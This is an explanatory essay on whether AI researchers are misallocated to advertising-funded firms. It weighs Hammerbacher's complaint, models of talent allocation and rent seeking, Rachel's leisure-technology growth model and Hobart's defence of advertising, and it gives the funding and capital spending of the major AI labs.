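# Is AI talent misallocated? Large firms, advertising money and the social cost of where researchers work

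## What misallocated talent means, and who pays for AI research

Economists say talent is misallocated when moving some workers to other work would increase what society as a whole gets from them. Jeff Hammerbacher made the best-known complaint of this kind about the technology industry in 2011: "The best minds of my generation are thinking about how to make people click ..." Hammerbacher, a mathematician, had joined Facebook in 2006 as one of its first hundred employees. He built a team there to study how people used the site, and left in 2008.

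The remark appeared in BusinessWeek's *This Tech Bubble Is Different* (2011). The reporter worried that earlier technology booms had left something useful behind, such as cheap microprocessors in the 1980s and internet infrastructure after 2000, while a boom in precise advertising might leave very little. Hammerbacher liked to ask how different the world would be if the companies had applied the same tools to great unsolved problems in science.

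Large firms employ a growing share of AI researchers and pay them more than universities can, and some of those firms depend on advertising revenue. This raises the larger question of whether the researchers, and the money behind them, would have done more good elsewhere. Hammerbacher clearly thought his own colleagues would have. Others thought the complaint was confused. Haldar, in *The best minds of my generation*, objected that getting people to click is just one application of very general technologies (warehouse-sized computers, distributed storage, machine learning) that serve many other purposes.

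Neither of them put a number on anything. To see what the numbers would have to measure, it helps to have a few terms.

### Private and social return

The private return on an activity is what a worker, project or firm earns from it. The social return is everything people gain from it minus everything they lose. In practice the two differ, sometimes by a lot. They would be equal if every benefit and harm had a price and the right person always paid it.

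One reason is externalities, which are benefits people don't pay for or harms they aren't compensated for. Examples include the hour a driver saves by using a free online map and the sleep a teenager loses by scrolling through a feed until three in the morning. Companies occasionally pay for the harms later. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), the accounts of Meta, Facebook's parent company, for July to September 2026 include a charge of $9.89 billion for a settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. The settlement doesn't measure the harm, but it brings into Meta's accounts a disputed harm to other people that they had previously left out.

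Another reason is business stealing, in which one firm gains sales only because a rival loses them. The BusinessWeek article describes engineers working late so that an advertisement for shoes will follow a shopper from website to website until the shopper gives in. If the shopper would otherwise have bought much the same pair somewhere else, the engineers have added close to nothing. But if the advertisement leads the shopper to a better pair at a lower price, they have created some new value. The advertising company's revenue can be the same in both cases, which is a large part of why this subject is hard.

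Rent seeking means trying to capture existing wealth instead of creating new wealth. Lobbying for a licence that keeps competitors out is a textbook example. Some critics of advertising think much of the work on ad targeting is also rent seeking.

Finally, counterfactual use is what the same people or money would have done otherwise. This is hard to judge in Hammerbacher's case. He came to Facebook from the investment bank Bear Stearns, where he was a quantitative analyst, so if Facebook had not hired him, he might have spent the next few years trading securities rather than curing disease. He later left Facebook to help found Cloudera, which adapted the web firms' data tools for other customers, including researchers looking for genes that cancer patients share. It is easy to say what the technology industry displaced in the case of his friend DJ Patil, who had worked on weather patterns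 and on detecting biological weapons before he moved to eBay and later to a photo-sharing start-up.

### One engineer, two answers

In a hypothetical example, an engineer brings $1.2 million a year to an advertising-funded platform, a free service that makes money by selling its users' attention to advertisers. Of this, $1.0 million is sales taken from rivals, so only $0.2 million is new value. At a university, the same engineer would have created $0.5 million of value for society.

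For a case as simple as this one, the accounting is:

social return = private return − business stealing + externalities

The last term counts benefits to outsiders as positive and harms to them as negative. It excludes rivals, whose losses the middle term already covers.

If there are no externalities, the engineer's social return at the platform is $1.2 million − $1.0 million = $0.2 million a year. At the university it would have been $0.5 million. Moving from the university to the platform therefore costs society $0.3 million a year, which makes it a misallocation of talent in the strict sense.

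If the platform's users also gain $0.6 million a year from the engineer's work without paying for it, the social return at the platform becomes 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.6 = $0.8 million, and the same move now adds $0.3 million. Economists call this unpaid gain consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay for it. The move benefits society overall only if that gain is more than $0.3 million a year.

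The engineer's salary does not appear in the sum because it only moves money from the platform's owners to the engineer, but it does determine where the engineer works. The platform comes out ahead at any salary below $1.2 million. The university cannot offer anything like that, since its research is worth $0.5 million in total and most of the people who benefit from it will never pay the university. So the engineer takes the platform's offer in both versions of the story. A high salary is good evidence of a high private return, but it is consistent with either version.

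The $0.5 million is as questionable as the $0.6 million. It is an estimate of the value of research that nobody has sold, and someone who put it at $0.9 million would reverse the conclusion again. The dispute over AI talent is about quantities like these, which have no market price, so people who agree on every salary and every line of the published accounts can still disagree about whether society has gained.

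### Who pays the main AI labs

An AI lab is an organisation, or a division of a larger firm, that develops advanced AI models. The following are six of the main American labs, their best-known models and the sources of money they depend on. The percentages are shares of the owner's revenue from July to September 2026.

| AI lab | Owner | Main sources of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Alphabet | Advertising (about 64%), cloud computing (24%) |
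| Meta's AI division (Muse) | Meta | Advertising (98%) |
| Microsoft's AI division (MAI) | Microsoft | Cloud computing and business software (83%); devices, games, search and advertising (17%) |
| Amazon's AI division (Nova) | Amazon | Retail and cloud computing, with a smaller advertising business |
| OpenAI (GPT) | A non-profit foundation, staff and investors, Microsoft among them | Paying customers and investors |
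| Anthropic (Claude) | Founders, staff and investors, Amazon and Google among them | Paying customers and investors |

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, took in $127.6 billion in those three months, about $82 billion (64%) of it from advertising, according to the advertising trade press report *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026). Advertising's share is falling quickly. It was 68% in the previous quarter, or $81.6 billion of $119.8 billion (PPC Land, 2026), and a little over 72% a year earlier. Advertising revenue has not shrunk, but Google's cloud business, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies, has doubled in a year to $30.7 billion.

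Profit is arguably the right measure here, though, rather than revenue, because advertising is usually said to support AI through a cross-subsidy, in which a firm pays for one activity (here, research) out of the profits of another. Even the 2011 BusinessWeek article conceded that Google was putting advertising profits into self-driving cars and moon robots. Alphabet's profit depends more on advertising than its revenue does. The cloud business had an operating income of $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The segment that holds Search and YouTube had $39.2 billion, or 78% of the two combined. That segment also sells things other than advertising, but advertising supplies about 85% of its revenue.

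Meta is the simpler case because almost all its revenue comes from advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter, and Xinhua put the advertising part at $63.06 billion, which leaves about $1.5 billion from everything else. If Meta funds AI research from its operations, almost all of that money comes from advertisers.

Together the two firms took in about $145 billion from advertising in the quarter, a yearly rate of $580 billion. Kint (2026), in *A $500 billion reminder of how the duopoly wins the internet*, wrote that Google and Meta had passed a yearly rate of $500 billion, and that this was half of the global advertising market. The claim has circulated since the summer. Kint runs Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers who compete with both firms for advertisers' money. The quarterly revenue supports the dollar figure, but checking the market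 share would require an estimate of all the advertising sold in the world, which Kint does not supply and no company's accounts contain.

Microsoft depends much less on advertising. Its quarterly revenue was $92.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Of this, $76.8 billion came from a segment built around cloud computing and business software, including $33.2 billion from its cloud platform, Azure. The other $15.5 billion came from a segment that combines search and advertising with Xbox and Windows licences for new computers, so search and advertising made up at most 17% of revenue, and surely less.

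Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic do not rely mainly on advertising either. Amazon sells goods and rents out computers. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for subscriptions and for use of their models, and raise further money from investors. Some of those investors are the large firms, so the columns of the table overlap. Microsoft booked a gain of $207 million on its OpenAI investments in the quarter, after a loss of $3.09 billion a year before. Google has put money into Anthropic, and some of Google's money comes from advertisers, so a researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic still works for a company funded partly by advertising.

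### The bill for data centres

Salaries are only part of the cost of a lab. Capital spending, which pays for lasting assets such as data centres and chips, has grown so fast that it now strains the finances of even the advertising firms. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in one quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that this was about $12.2 billion more than the operating income of the segment that holds Search and YouTube, and 121% of the cash from all of Alphabet's operations. To cover the gap, the company issued $28.7 billion of notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares.

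Alphabet has also committed to spend much more. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in the company's quarterly filing, including for chips, servers, electricity and video rights.

Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion, or 54% of its revenue. The entire company was worth $65 billion in 2011, according to the BusinessWeek article. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in all of 2026, and in the third quarter it too spent more cash than it took in.

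Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, about three-quarters of it on short-lived equipment such as processors. Unlike its rivals, it still had cash left over, according to the Chinese financial news report *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026). On its earnings call, the company said it expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter (陆, *微软最新财报出炉*, 2026).

That makes about $131 billion in three months for the three firms, though they count leases somewhat differently. Advertising still funds much of this spending at Alphabet and nearly all of it at Meta, but lenders, new shareholders and cloud customers now fund some of it too. The totals are not research budgets, because they cover far more equipment than the labs use for research and leave out researchers' pay. A data centre can be used to train a new model one week and to rank advertisements or serve a cloud customer the next, and Alphabet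 also sells its own AI chips to other firms.

### Funded by advertising, large, or few

Critics of the present arrangement often complain all at once that the labs' owners depend on advertising revenue, that they are large, and that there are few of them. These are separate facts, and each could change without the others. All three apply to Meta, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

If Meta replaced advertising with a monthly user fee that brought in the same revenue, its size and number of rivals would stay the same. The work it pays engineers to do would change, because it could no longer sell an extra hour of a user's attention. If a court instead split Meta in two, there would be one more independent firm and each half would be smaller, but both would still depend on advertising revenue and might well compete harder for the same users' attention.

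In real companies, too, size, reliance on advertising and work on the most advanced models do not always go together. Microsoft is very large and gets little of its money from advertising. Color, a photo-sharing start-up in the 2011 article, was seven months old and expected to make money from local advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic get their revenue mainly from customers, and they are two of the few places where a researcher can work on the most advanced models. A firm's use of advertising can also change. Google has carried advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, since May 2025.

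The distinction matters for what counts as evidence. If researchers become less inventive after they join very large companies, the cause would be the size of the company, and the problem would apply to Microsoft as much as to Meta. If a handful of labs all pursue the same research programme and neglect a better one, the cause would be having few independent decision-makers, and a ban on advertising would do nothing about it. Harm to social media users counts against advertising money only to the extent that a service funded by subscriptions would have done less harm.

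## The view that advertising draws talent away from more valuable work

If advertising work adds as little as Hammerbacher's complaint implies, it is odd that the people with the widest choice of jobs keep choosing it. The best-known explanation comes from a paper that was not about advertising, *The Allocation of Talent* (1991). In it, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny asked why the ablest people start firms in some countries and join the army, the bureaucracy or the church in others. They argued that able people go wherever ability pays best, and that this pay need not reflect how much the work benefits others.

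### Where ability pays best

Some talents are useful in only one career. A great singer, for example, would earn far less doing anything else. But intelligence and energy are useful almost everywhere, so people with plenty of both can choose among many careers. Murphy and colleagues assume that these people choose the career in which being slightly better than others brings the largest reward.

Where talented people choose to work depends partly on the size of the market. A gifted athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player than the best volleyball player, because far more people pay to watch tennis. It also depends on how many people one person's work can reach. A surgeon can operate for at most sixteen hours a day, whereas an inventor can put an idea into a product and sell it to everyone. And it depends on how much of the gain the person gets to keep, which is little if a large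 team shares the credit or rivals can copy the idea freely. Whether the work creates wealth or only moves it around does not affect the choice, and the chemist Lavoisier, for example, worked mainly as a tax collector.

The ablest people end up running things for a simple arithmetical reason. In the model an entrepreneur's profit is

profit = technology × ability × output of the workforce − wages

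Suppose one entrepreneur has revenue of $100 and a wage bill of $60, and so keeps $40. A second, twice as able, with the same workers and technology, has revenue of $200 and the same wage bill, and so keeps $140. If both were employees, the second would earn only twice as much as the first. The abler entrepreneur will also want to hire more people, which widens the gap further.

In the model, everyone later copies the best technique that any entrepreneur has found, so the best entrepreneur's ability sets the growth rate of the whole economy. This is an extreme assumption, but it makes the harm from losing that person easy to see. Other people, called rent seekers, live by taking a share of the entrepreneurs' profits through bribes, lawsuits or fees. If rent seekers can operate on a larger scale than producers, the most able people will become rent seekers. The economy then loses the labour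 they employ, and producers have less reason to produce. Worse, the best remaining entrepreneur is less able than before, so growth slows permanently.

Talent can be misallocated even when nobody is seeking rents. Murphy and colleagues also consider two productive industries, one of which allows larger firms. All the ablest people go into that one. The second-ablest person in the country would have led progress in the other industry, but adds nothing to progress in this one, because someone abler already determines its rate. A critic of advertising could use this result without claiming that advertising is worthless, only that the tenth-best engineer on an advertising system would have been the best one somewhere else.

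Murphy and colleagues were describing lawyers, traders and officials, but their description also fits online advertising fairly well. The market is so large that a 0.1% increase in Google's and Meta's combined advertising revenue would bring in $580 million a year. Software spreads one person's ability over billions of users at almost no extra cost. Clicks are easy to count, so the employer can tell whose work succeeded. Murphy and colleagues thought the main reason so many talented Americans went into rent seeking was probably that results there were easy to observe and reward. In a mature manufacturing firm, by contrast, it is very hard to tell which engineer deserves the credit.

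All of this would draw talent to advertising whether or not advertising were rent seeking. Murphy and colleagues admit that hardly any activity is purely productive or purely rent seeking. Financial traders do useful work by bringing prices closer to what assets are worth, but most of their income comes from the losing side of their trades. Advertising is also a mixture, and the theory of occupational choice doesn't determine the proportions.

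### Engineers, lawyers and growth

The theory is difficult to test because no country counts its rent seekers. Murphy and colleagues instead used university enrolment data from UNESCO. They used engineering enrolments as a proxy for talent going into entrepreneurship and law enrolments as a proxy for talent going into rent seeking, and compared both with the growth of income per person in 91 countries from 1970 to 1985. They also looked separately at the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, because small countries often send their students abroad and may have less reliable data.

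The table gives the change in yearly growth, in percentage points, associated with a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a country's students in each subject. An increase of that size would roughly double the average share.

| Countries | What the comparison holds constant | Engineering | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Income in 1960 | +0.54 | −0.31 (could be chance) |
| 55 | Income in 1960 | +1.25 | −0.65 (could be chance) |
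| 91 | Also investment, schooling, government spending and coups | −0.10 (could be chance) | −0.24 (could be chance) |
| 55 | The same | +0.54 (borderline) | −0.78 |

The evidence for the half of the theory about engineers is weaker than the first two rows suggest. When Murphy and colleagues controlled for investment, primary schooling, government consumption and political upheaval, the engineering effect disappeared in the full set of countries and shrank by more than half in the smaller one. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to school. Perhaps, as they put it, "some countries just do things right", and having many engineering students is one more sign of it. Fast industrial growth will also attract students to engineering, so high enrolment may be a result of growth rather than its cause.

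The result for law is nearly the reverse. It is weak in most of the comparisons, but in the 55 countries with larger student populations it gets a little stronger with the extra controls. Murphy and colleagues took this to mean that lawyers do harm mainly because they might have been innovators instead. They also wrote that they did not know the underlying cause of these relationships, which is fair, since a comparison of 55 countries over fifteen years can establish little about causes.

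The data are more awkward to apply to advertising because they classify people by what they studied. Someone who studied engineering and now tunes an advertising auction counts as an engineer, so the measure puts Hammerbacher's colleagues on the productive side. Anyone who uses the theory against advertising has to argue that these engineers do the same kind of work as the lawyers, and the regressions cannot test that claim.

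### Why better technology can increase the taking

Murphy and colleagues treat creating wealth and taking it from others as separate careers, but in modern companies the same people often do both. A retailer's data team, for example, may work out both which products customers want and how to win customers from a competitor. Glode and Ordoñez (2025), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, ask how firms divide their staff between the two activities and how better technology affects that division.

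Their simplest model has two rival firms. Each can put its resources into creating surplus (value beyond what the product costs to make) or into taking some of the other firm's surplus. Each firm's payoff is

payoff = own surplus × (1 − share the rival takes) + rival's surplus × share taken from the rival

Suppose a new data tool doubles the surplus that an hour of creative work produces in both firms. An hour spent taking the rival's surplus then also brings in twice as much, because there is twice as much to take. Since both rewards rise by the same proportion, neither firm has a reason to move anyone from one kind of work to the other.

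If the tool also makes taking slightly more effective, an hour of taking brings in more than before. An hour of creating brings in relatively less, because the rival has become better at carrying off the result. Both changes move staff towards taking, and nothing offsets them. Glode and Ordoñez therefore conclude that a general improvement in technology will shift effort towards taking, even if it does far more for creating.

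In their numerical example, each firm divides 25 units of resources between creating and taking, and technology improves both equally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Solving their equation at a technology level of 0.5 gives 13 units for creating and 12 for taking. At 0.98, each firm puts only 5 units into creating and 20 into taking. Output is still much higher than at 0.5, because each unit put into creating produces far more. But it is about 13% below what the firms could have produced by leaving each other alone, compared with about 3% at 0.5. Near the very top of the scale, further improvements in technology reduce output.

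In this model, firms need the same scarce people for both activities, so they bid against one another to hire them. Under some conditions, this pushes these workers' pay above what they would be worth in an economy where everyone was creating. Data scientists' salaries could then rise while the social return on their work falls.

How much of this applies to advertising is a matter of judgement. Glode and Ordoñez apply their model to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. The same technology helps honest dealers offer better prices and predatory ones trade ahead of large orders. Their broad list of taking activities includes imitating a rival's innovation and charging unsophisticated customers more, but in the model taking is always a pure transfer. The model therefore overstates the waste in advertising to the extent that advertisements lead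 shoppers to products that suit them better.

The direction of the result also depends on the technology. Glode and Ordoñez show that it can reverse if progress raises the return on creating by a larger proportion than the return on taking, after allowing for what rivals do. They think progress raises the return on taking proportionally more in most real cases of rent seeking. This is plausible for tools that track and predict people's behaviour, but the result comes from a model, not from measurements of any industry.

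### Free products and shorter hours

Critics of advertising-funded platforms object not only to business stealing but also to the free products, such as feeds and videos, that bring in the audience. In *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (2022), the economist Łukasz Rachel presents a model in which these products slow down the rest of the economy. The paper covers inventions that make free time more enjoyable, cost nothing to use, and earn money by capturing attention, from broadcast television to social media. Rachel cites a survey estimate that about 4 billion people used social media in 2020, for an average of more than two hours a day.

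A person in the model cares about consumption and leisure according to the formula

u = log c + M^ζ(1 − h)

Here u is the person's wellbeing, c is consumption, h is the share of time spent working, and 1 − h is the share spent on leisure. M is the number of free products. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how much a wider choice of these products improves an hour of leisure. If ζ were zero, M would make no difference and this would be a textbook model of work and leisure.

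The effect on working hours takes three lines to derive. An extra hour of work earns a wage w, and since consumption enters as a logarithm, that wage adds w/c to wellbeing. The same hour spent on leisure would have added M^ζ. People work up to the point where the two are equal:

w/c = M^ζ

When the economy grows steadily, earnings from work remain a constant multiple of consumption. Call that multiple Φ, so that wh/c = Φ and w/c = Φ/h. Putting this into the previous line gives

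h = Φ · M^(−ζ)

More free products reduce the hours people work, but a higher wage does not, because consumption rises with it. If ζ is 0.5 and M rises by 21%, then M^ζ rises by 10%, because the square root of 1.21 is 1.1. Hours are divided by 1.1, so they fall by about 9%, and a 40-hour week shrinks to a little over 36 hours.

So far nobody is worse off, since people have freely chosen to work less and enjoy themselves more. The trouble comes from a second equation, which describes how an economy acquires new ideas:

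Ȧ = L_A · A^ϕ

A is the stock of productive ideas outside the leisure industry, and Ȧ is the number added each year. L_A is the total number of hours that researchers work. The exponent ϕ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Rachel assumes that it is less than 1, in line with evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. As a result, steady growth needs ever more hours of research:

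growth of ideas = (growth of population + growth of hours per person) ÷ (1 − ϕ)

With population growing at 1% a year, constant hours and ϕ at 0.5, the stock of ideas grows at 2% a year. If hours per person instead shrink by 0.4% a year, the stock grows at (1 − 0.4) ÷ 0.5, or 1.2%. Researchers' hours fall along with everyone else's, and each hour they don't work leaves future workers less productive than they would have been. People don't take this into account when they decide how to spend an evening, so it is an externality.

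Platforms also hire researchers directly to invent their feeds, and pay them with advertisers' money. That money comes out of the profits of the firms that advertise, which makes it less profitable to invent an ordinary product and more profitable to invent a free one. Rachel reports that, by a rough measure from OECD data, the leisure industries' share of research spending in industrialised countries more than doubled between 2005 and 2014.

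The second channel, the movement of researchers to the platforms, is much closer to the original complaint about talent, but it is the smaller of the two in the model. With Rachel's values, his formulas imply that a little under 4% of researchers move from other work to the platforms. If hours stayed the same, this would eventually leave the stock of other ideas about 7% below where it would have been, growing as fast as before. Shorter hours lower the annual growth rate itself by 0.8 percentage points, which in ten years does as much damage as the loss of researchers ever does. Most of the harm in Rachel's model therefore comes from how users spend their time, and would remain even if the platforms' engineers had no talent for other work.

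All workers in Rachel's model are alike, whereas Murphy and colleagues' argument depends on a few people mattering far more than the rest. If the platforms take the best 4% of researchers rather than an average 4%, the loss is larger than Rachel's formulas imply.

### Up to half of the productivity slowdown

Rachel estimates that free leisure products could account for up to half of the slowdown in productivity growth since the Second World War, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. These products cost less than 1% of national income to make, but they can have such a large effect because any number of people can use the same one at once. A few inventors can therefore change how billions of people spend their free time.

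He calls the exercise illustrative, not a formal calibration, and the result depends heavily on a few choices. In the model, the first platforms appear in 1950, with the spread of television, so most of the period has nothing to do with social media or AI researchers. He assumes that population grows at 1% a year and sets ϕ to 0.5 so that growth before television is 2%.

The most important choice is the value of ζ. Rachel sets it at 0.33 because this makes working hours fall by 0.4% a year, their long-run average decline across countries. The calculation therefore assumes that free products explain the entire decline, and estimates how that decline affects productivity. But hours were already falling before television, and Rachel cites an estimate that leisure technology explains only about 7% of the change in how people used their time between 1900 and 1950. Other causes were therefore reducing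 hours then, and may still be.

Working hours may also have fallen because the entertainment people pay for has become cheaper. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) found that falling recreation prices could explain a large part of the decline in working hours in OECD countries. This explanation overlaps with the one based on free products, since people watch free programmes on cheap televisions. But if free products caused only half of the decline, the formula above would give 0.4 points of lost growth a year from them instead of 0.8.

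The model also wrongly implies that the share of an economy's resources going into research should have fallen as growth slowed. That share has risen over the decades, and Rachel suggests globalisation and better information technology as possible reasons. His estimate is best read as showing that a small industry could have a large effect on growth, and it is much weaker evidence that this one did.

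### Too many free products, or too few

Slower growth does not necessarily leave people worse off, since they get free leisure technology in return. Rachel has changed his position more than once on whether this is a bad exchange. In a summary for general readers, he wrote that it was unclear whether there was too much free leisure technology or too little (Rachel, 2019). In a draft the following year, he concluded that the loss of productivity outweighed the enjoyment, "leaving societies persistently worse-off" (Rachel, 2020). He repeated the phrase in the March 2022 draft (Rachel, March 2022). By November 2022 he had removed it, and he wrote in the abstract only that the amount of research on leisure products is inefficient, without specifying whether there is too much or too little.

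The harsher verdict, that society is worse off with free products, depends entirely on shorter working hours leading to fewer ideas. In March, Rachel compared an economy with free products to the same economy without them. People in the first consume less, and the shortfall grows every year. They also have better leisure, and that benefit grows slowly at first and then faster and faster, so it must eventually exceed the loss. But with his values, it takes about 275 years for the benefit to start growing faster than the loss, and longer still for people to come out ahead. He also showed that if productivity growth did not depend on how long people work, the benefit would exceed the loss from the start.

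In the same draft, Rachel also found that platforms supply far fewer free products than would be best for everyone, leaving aside research on ordinary products. The two results are compatible because the industry could have done more harm than good through its effect on growth even if users would like more of its products than advertisers will pay for.

Platforms in the model have no reason to care how much users enjoy their products. They cannot charge users, because a rival could copy any product and give it away at no cost. They earn money only by selling attention, so they invent new products until the cost of one more equals the advertising revenue it would bring in. The number of products therefore depends on how much firms want to advertise, while the best number for society depends on how much an extra product is worth to all users combined. Because advertisers' demand is unconnected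 to users' enjoyment, the market could produce too many products or too few.

Under Rachel's November formulas and with his values, the market makes too many free products only if users are almost indifferent to them. It puts about 1.3% of workers into making these products, however much users like them. Let v be the weight of free products in people's wellbeing relative to ordinary consumption. Below about 0.217, an extra free product would make people worse off, a case Rachel excludes by assumption. The market makes too many free products when v is between 0.217 and 0.226, and too few when v is higher. The shortfall grows quickly, and at 0.3 the best share of workers would be about 9%.

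This conclusion is unwelcome for critics of social media, but they can challenge the comparison on three grounds. It again leaves out the damage to other research. It also treats each country separately, although a platform can sell advertisements wherever its product is popular, and Rachel concedes that this would draw more people into the industry. Most importantly, it assumes that people use a product because it is good for them. If some products are habit-forming, use is a poor guide to enjoyment, which is why experiments on what social media is worth to its users are so important to this argument.

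In Rachel's model, advertising itself does no direct harm to society, because it uses up only the attention of people who are already watching. Firms advertise only to stand out from one another, and when they all advertise equally, the effects cancel out. Any harm comes from what platforms do to get people watching.

### A tax on digital advertising

Economists who hold this view usually propose a tax. Glode and Ordoñez give a general reason to prefer a tax to a subsidy for useful work. They argue that making productive work more productive also gives rivals more to take, so a government should reduce the reward for taking, for instance by taxing its returns more heavily. They do not propose a tax on advertising, and the estimates they cite of externalities by profession single out finance and law.

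In 2019, the economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital advertisements, with higher rates for larger companies. He hoped it would lead platforms to switch to subscriptions. Daron Acemoglu also worries about AI systems built for manipulation, and in 2024 he and Simon Johnson called for a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

Governments have set rates far below that. Austria introduced a 5% tax on online advertising in 2020, and Britain a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. In 2021 Maryland became the first American state to tax digital advertising, at rates from 2.5% to 10%. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled on free-speech grounds against a clause that stopped companies from showing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, but it left the tax itself in place.

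In 2024, Canada brought into force a digital services tax of 3% on large companies' revenue from Canadian users through online advertising, social media, marketplaces and the sale of user data. The United States objected that the tax fell mainly on American firms, and broke off trade talks. On 29 June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax so that the talks could resume. Other countries could face the same objection, since most of the companies that such a tax would reach are American.

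The main economic objection is that the platforms will pass the tax on to advertisers. After the Austrian and British taxes took effect, Google added 5% to advertisers' bills for ads shown in Austria and 2% for ads shown in Britain. Small businesses then pay much of a tax intended for Google, and their customers may pay some of it too. Supporters can reply that higher prices will reduce advertising, which is part of the tax's purpose.

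In Rachel's model, a tax that took half of the platforms' advertising revenue would roughly halve the share of workers making free products, from about 1.3% to 0.7%. By his formulas, though, only about one in six of the workers released would go into other research, and the rest would make ordinary goods. The long-run growth rate would not recover either, because it depends on how strongly free products draw people away from work and not on how much advertisers spend. The tax would also worsen any existing shortage of free products.

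The model gives more support to Romer's hope that platforms would turn to subscriptions. Rachel shows that if platforms charged users directly and earned nothing from advertising, they would supply the right number of products, at least in the version without research on other things. But this holds only if the law stops rivals from copying a product and giving it away, and if the firms that make ordinary goods have no market power. A tax on advertising would not create either condition. As long as anyone can offer a free copy, a platform that responds to the tax by charging a fee will lose its users.

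## The view that the talent is well used

Romer hoped that a tax would push platforms towards subscriptions. Meta has already tried a subscription in Europe, offering its apps without advertisements for €10 to €13 a month. Fewer than 1% of users signed up, according to *In Defense of the Ad Economy*, an article by Byrne Hobart in his finance newsletter, The Diff. Hobart argues that advertising is a better way to pay for online services than its critics think.

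Hobart defends the money. Others who think the industry uses its talent well defend the engineering skills, the research that advertising profits have paid for, or the value of AI. Someone could accept any one of these defences and reject the rest.

### Advertising as a way of paying

Low demand for the paid version might only mean that Meta charged too much. The price was about twice what Meta earned from an average user, and the company later cut it to between €6 and €8. But the people who most dislike advertisements presumably value their time highly, and even most of them declined. Snapchat has done better, with 16 million subscribers, but they are only 3% of its daily users, and only the more expensive plans remove the advertisements.

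Hobart thinks advertising succeeds partly because it works like price discrimination, which means charging customers different amounts for the same thing. Suppose a service costs €20 a month to run and has ten users. Nine would pay at most €1 a month and the tenth would pay €15. A fee of €1 brings in €10, and a fee of €15 brings in €15, so no single fee covers the cost. Now suppose advertisers will pay €1 a month to reach each of the nine and €15 to reach the tenth, who is about to buy a car. Revenue is then €24, which covers the cost, and all ten get the service.

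Advertising revenue also rises with use, because heavy users see more advertisements, yet they don't have to decide whether the next newspaper article is worth 73 cents. This gives a platform a reason to improve its product. YouTube's first videos were 320 by 240 pixels, and full high definition costs far more to store and send. YouTube paid for it because people watch more when the picture is better. This partly answers Rachel, in whose model platforms have no reason to care how much anyone enjoys the product.

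Hobart's most original argument is that paid advertising reduces the total amount of manipulation that users see. Somebody will try to exploit any audience, and a spammer who ruins one site can move to the next. A platform that sells advertisements expects to profit from the same audience for years, so it has a reason to keep spammers out. Facebook, for example, cut the reach of messages about the game FarmVille, although the game's maker, Zynga, was a significant source of its revenue. Hobart discloses that he owns shares in Meta and Alphabet.

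Hobart himself raises the best objection to all this. People give up time more readily than money, even when they would rather have spent it on something else, and a service can keep them all evening when they only meant to check it quickly. He writes that markets are good at supplying what people want, but that the market "doesn't have a good way to help you choose what you want". He hopes that employees who hold shares will look after users' attention as a long-term asset, but admits that the platforms are far from doing this now.

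If self-control is the problem, charging by use makes it worse. A free service funded by advertising in effect charges by use, because it earns more the longer someone scrolls, and so it tends to earn the most from the users with the least self-control. A subscriber who scrolls until three in the morning brings in no extra revenue and uses a little extra bandwidth.

The comparison with price discrimination is also loose. Hobart admits he is stretching the term, since the money comes from advertisers, not users. Advertisers pay according to what a user is likely to buy, which may have little to do with how much the user values the service. The two amounts were equal in the example above only by assumption. The European figure measures how much people would pay to avoid advertisements, not how much they value the apps.

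Hobart defends advertising as a way to fund services. Even if he is right on every point, he has not shown that one more engineer does more good working on ad targeting than elsewhere. The engineer in the earlier example was well placed only if users gained more than $0.3 million a year from the work, and his defense of advertising gives no way to calculate that gain.

### Tools that spread beyond advertising

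Haldar would say this is the wrong thing to measure, because the engineer's work has uses far beyond the advertisement. He compared Hammerbacher's complaint to the claim that an aircraft carrier exists to keep the flag on its mast afloat.

Good examples support his view. In 2004 two Google engineers, Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, published a description of MapReduce, a method for splitting one large computation across thousands of cheap machines. Google used it for jobs such as building its search index. Outside programmers wrote a free version called Hadoop, and in 2009 the computational biologist Michael Schatz used it to match short fragments of DNA against a reference genome. Hadoop is one of the best cases against Hammerbacher's complaint, and his later company, Cloudera, built its business on it.

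The libraries that researchers use to train neural networks are another example. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch a little over a year later, both free. These libraries automatically work out how to adjust each of a network's parameters and run the arithmetic on graphics chips, so a physicist or biologist can train a network without writing the code for either. A group led from Columbia University used PyTorch to rebuild a protein program from Google's DeepMind so that other scientists could retrain it.

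Some of this might have happened anyway, because universities and research institutes were already making such tools. The Université de Montréal had a library called Theano years before TensorFlow, and PyTorch grew out of Torch, which began at a Swiss research institute. In 2017 the Montreal group stopped major work on Theano because companies with more engineers were offering good alternatives. The companies seem to have done the job better in some respects, but also to have done some work that was already under way.

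Haldar's argument depends on the engineers' skills being general, but so does Hammerbacher's complaint. If ad engineers could do nothing else, society would lose very little by employing them on advertisements. The more widely useful their skills are, the more society loses when they do low-value work. Showing that they can do more than work on ads therefore doesn't answer Hammerbacher, who was complaining about how they spent their time. The spillovers from MapReduce and PyTorch count in favour of employing the engineers who built them, but do much less to justify employing a colleague to adjust an ad auction.

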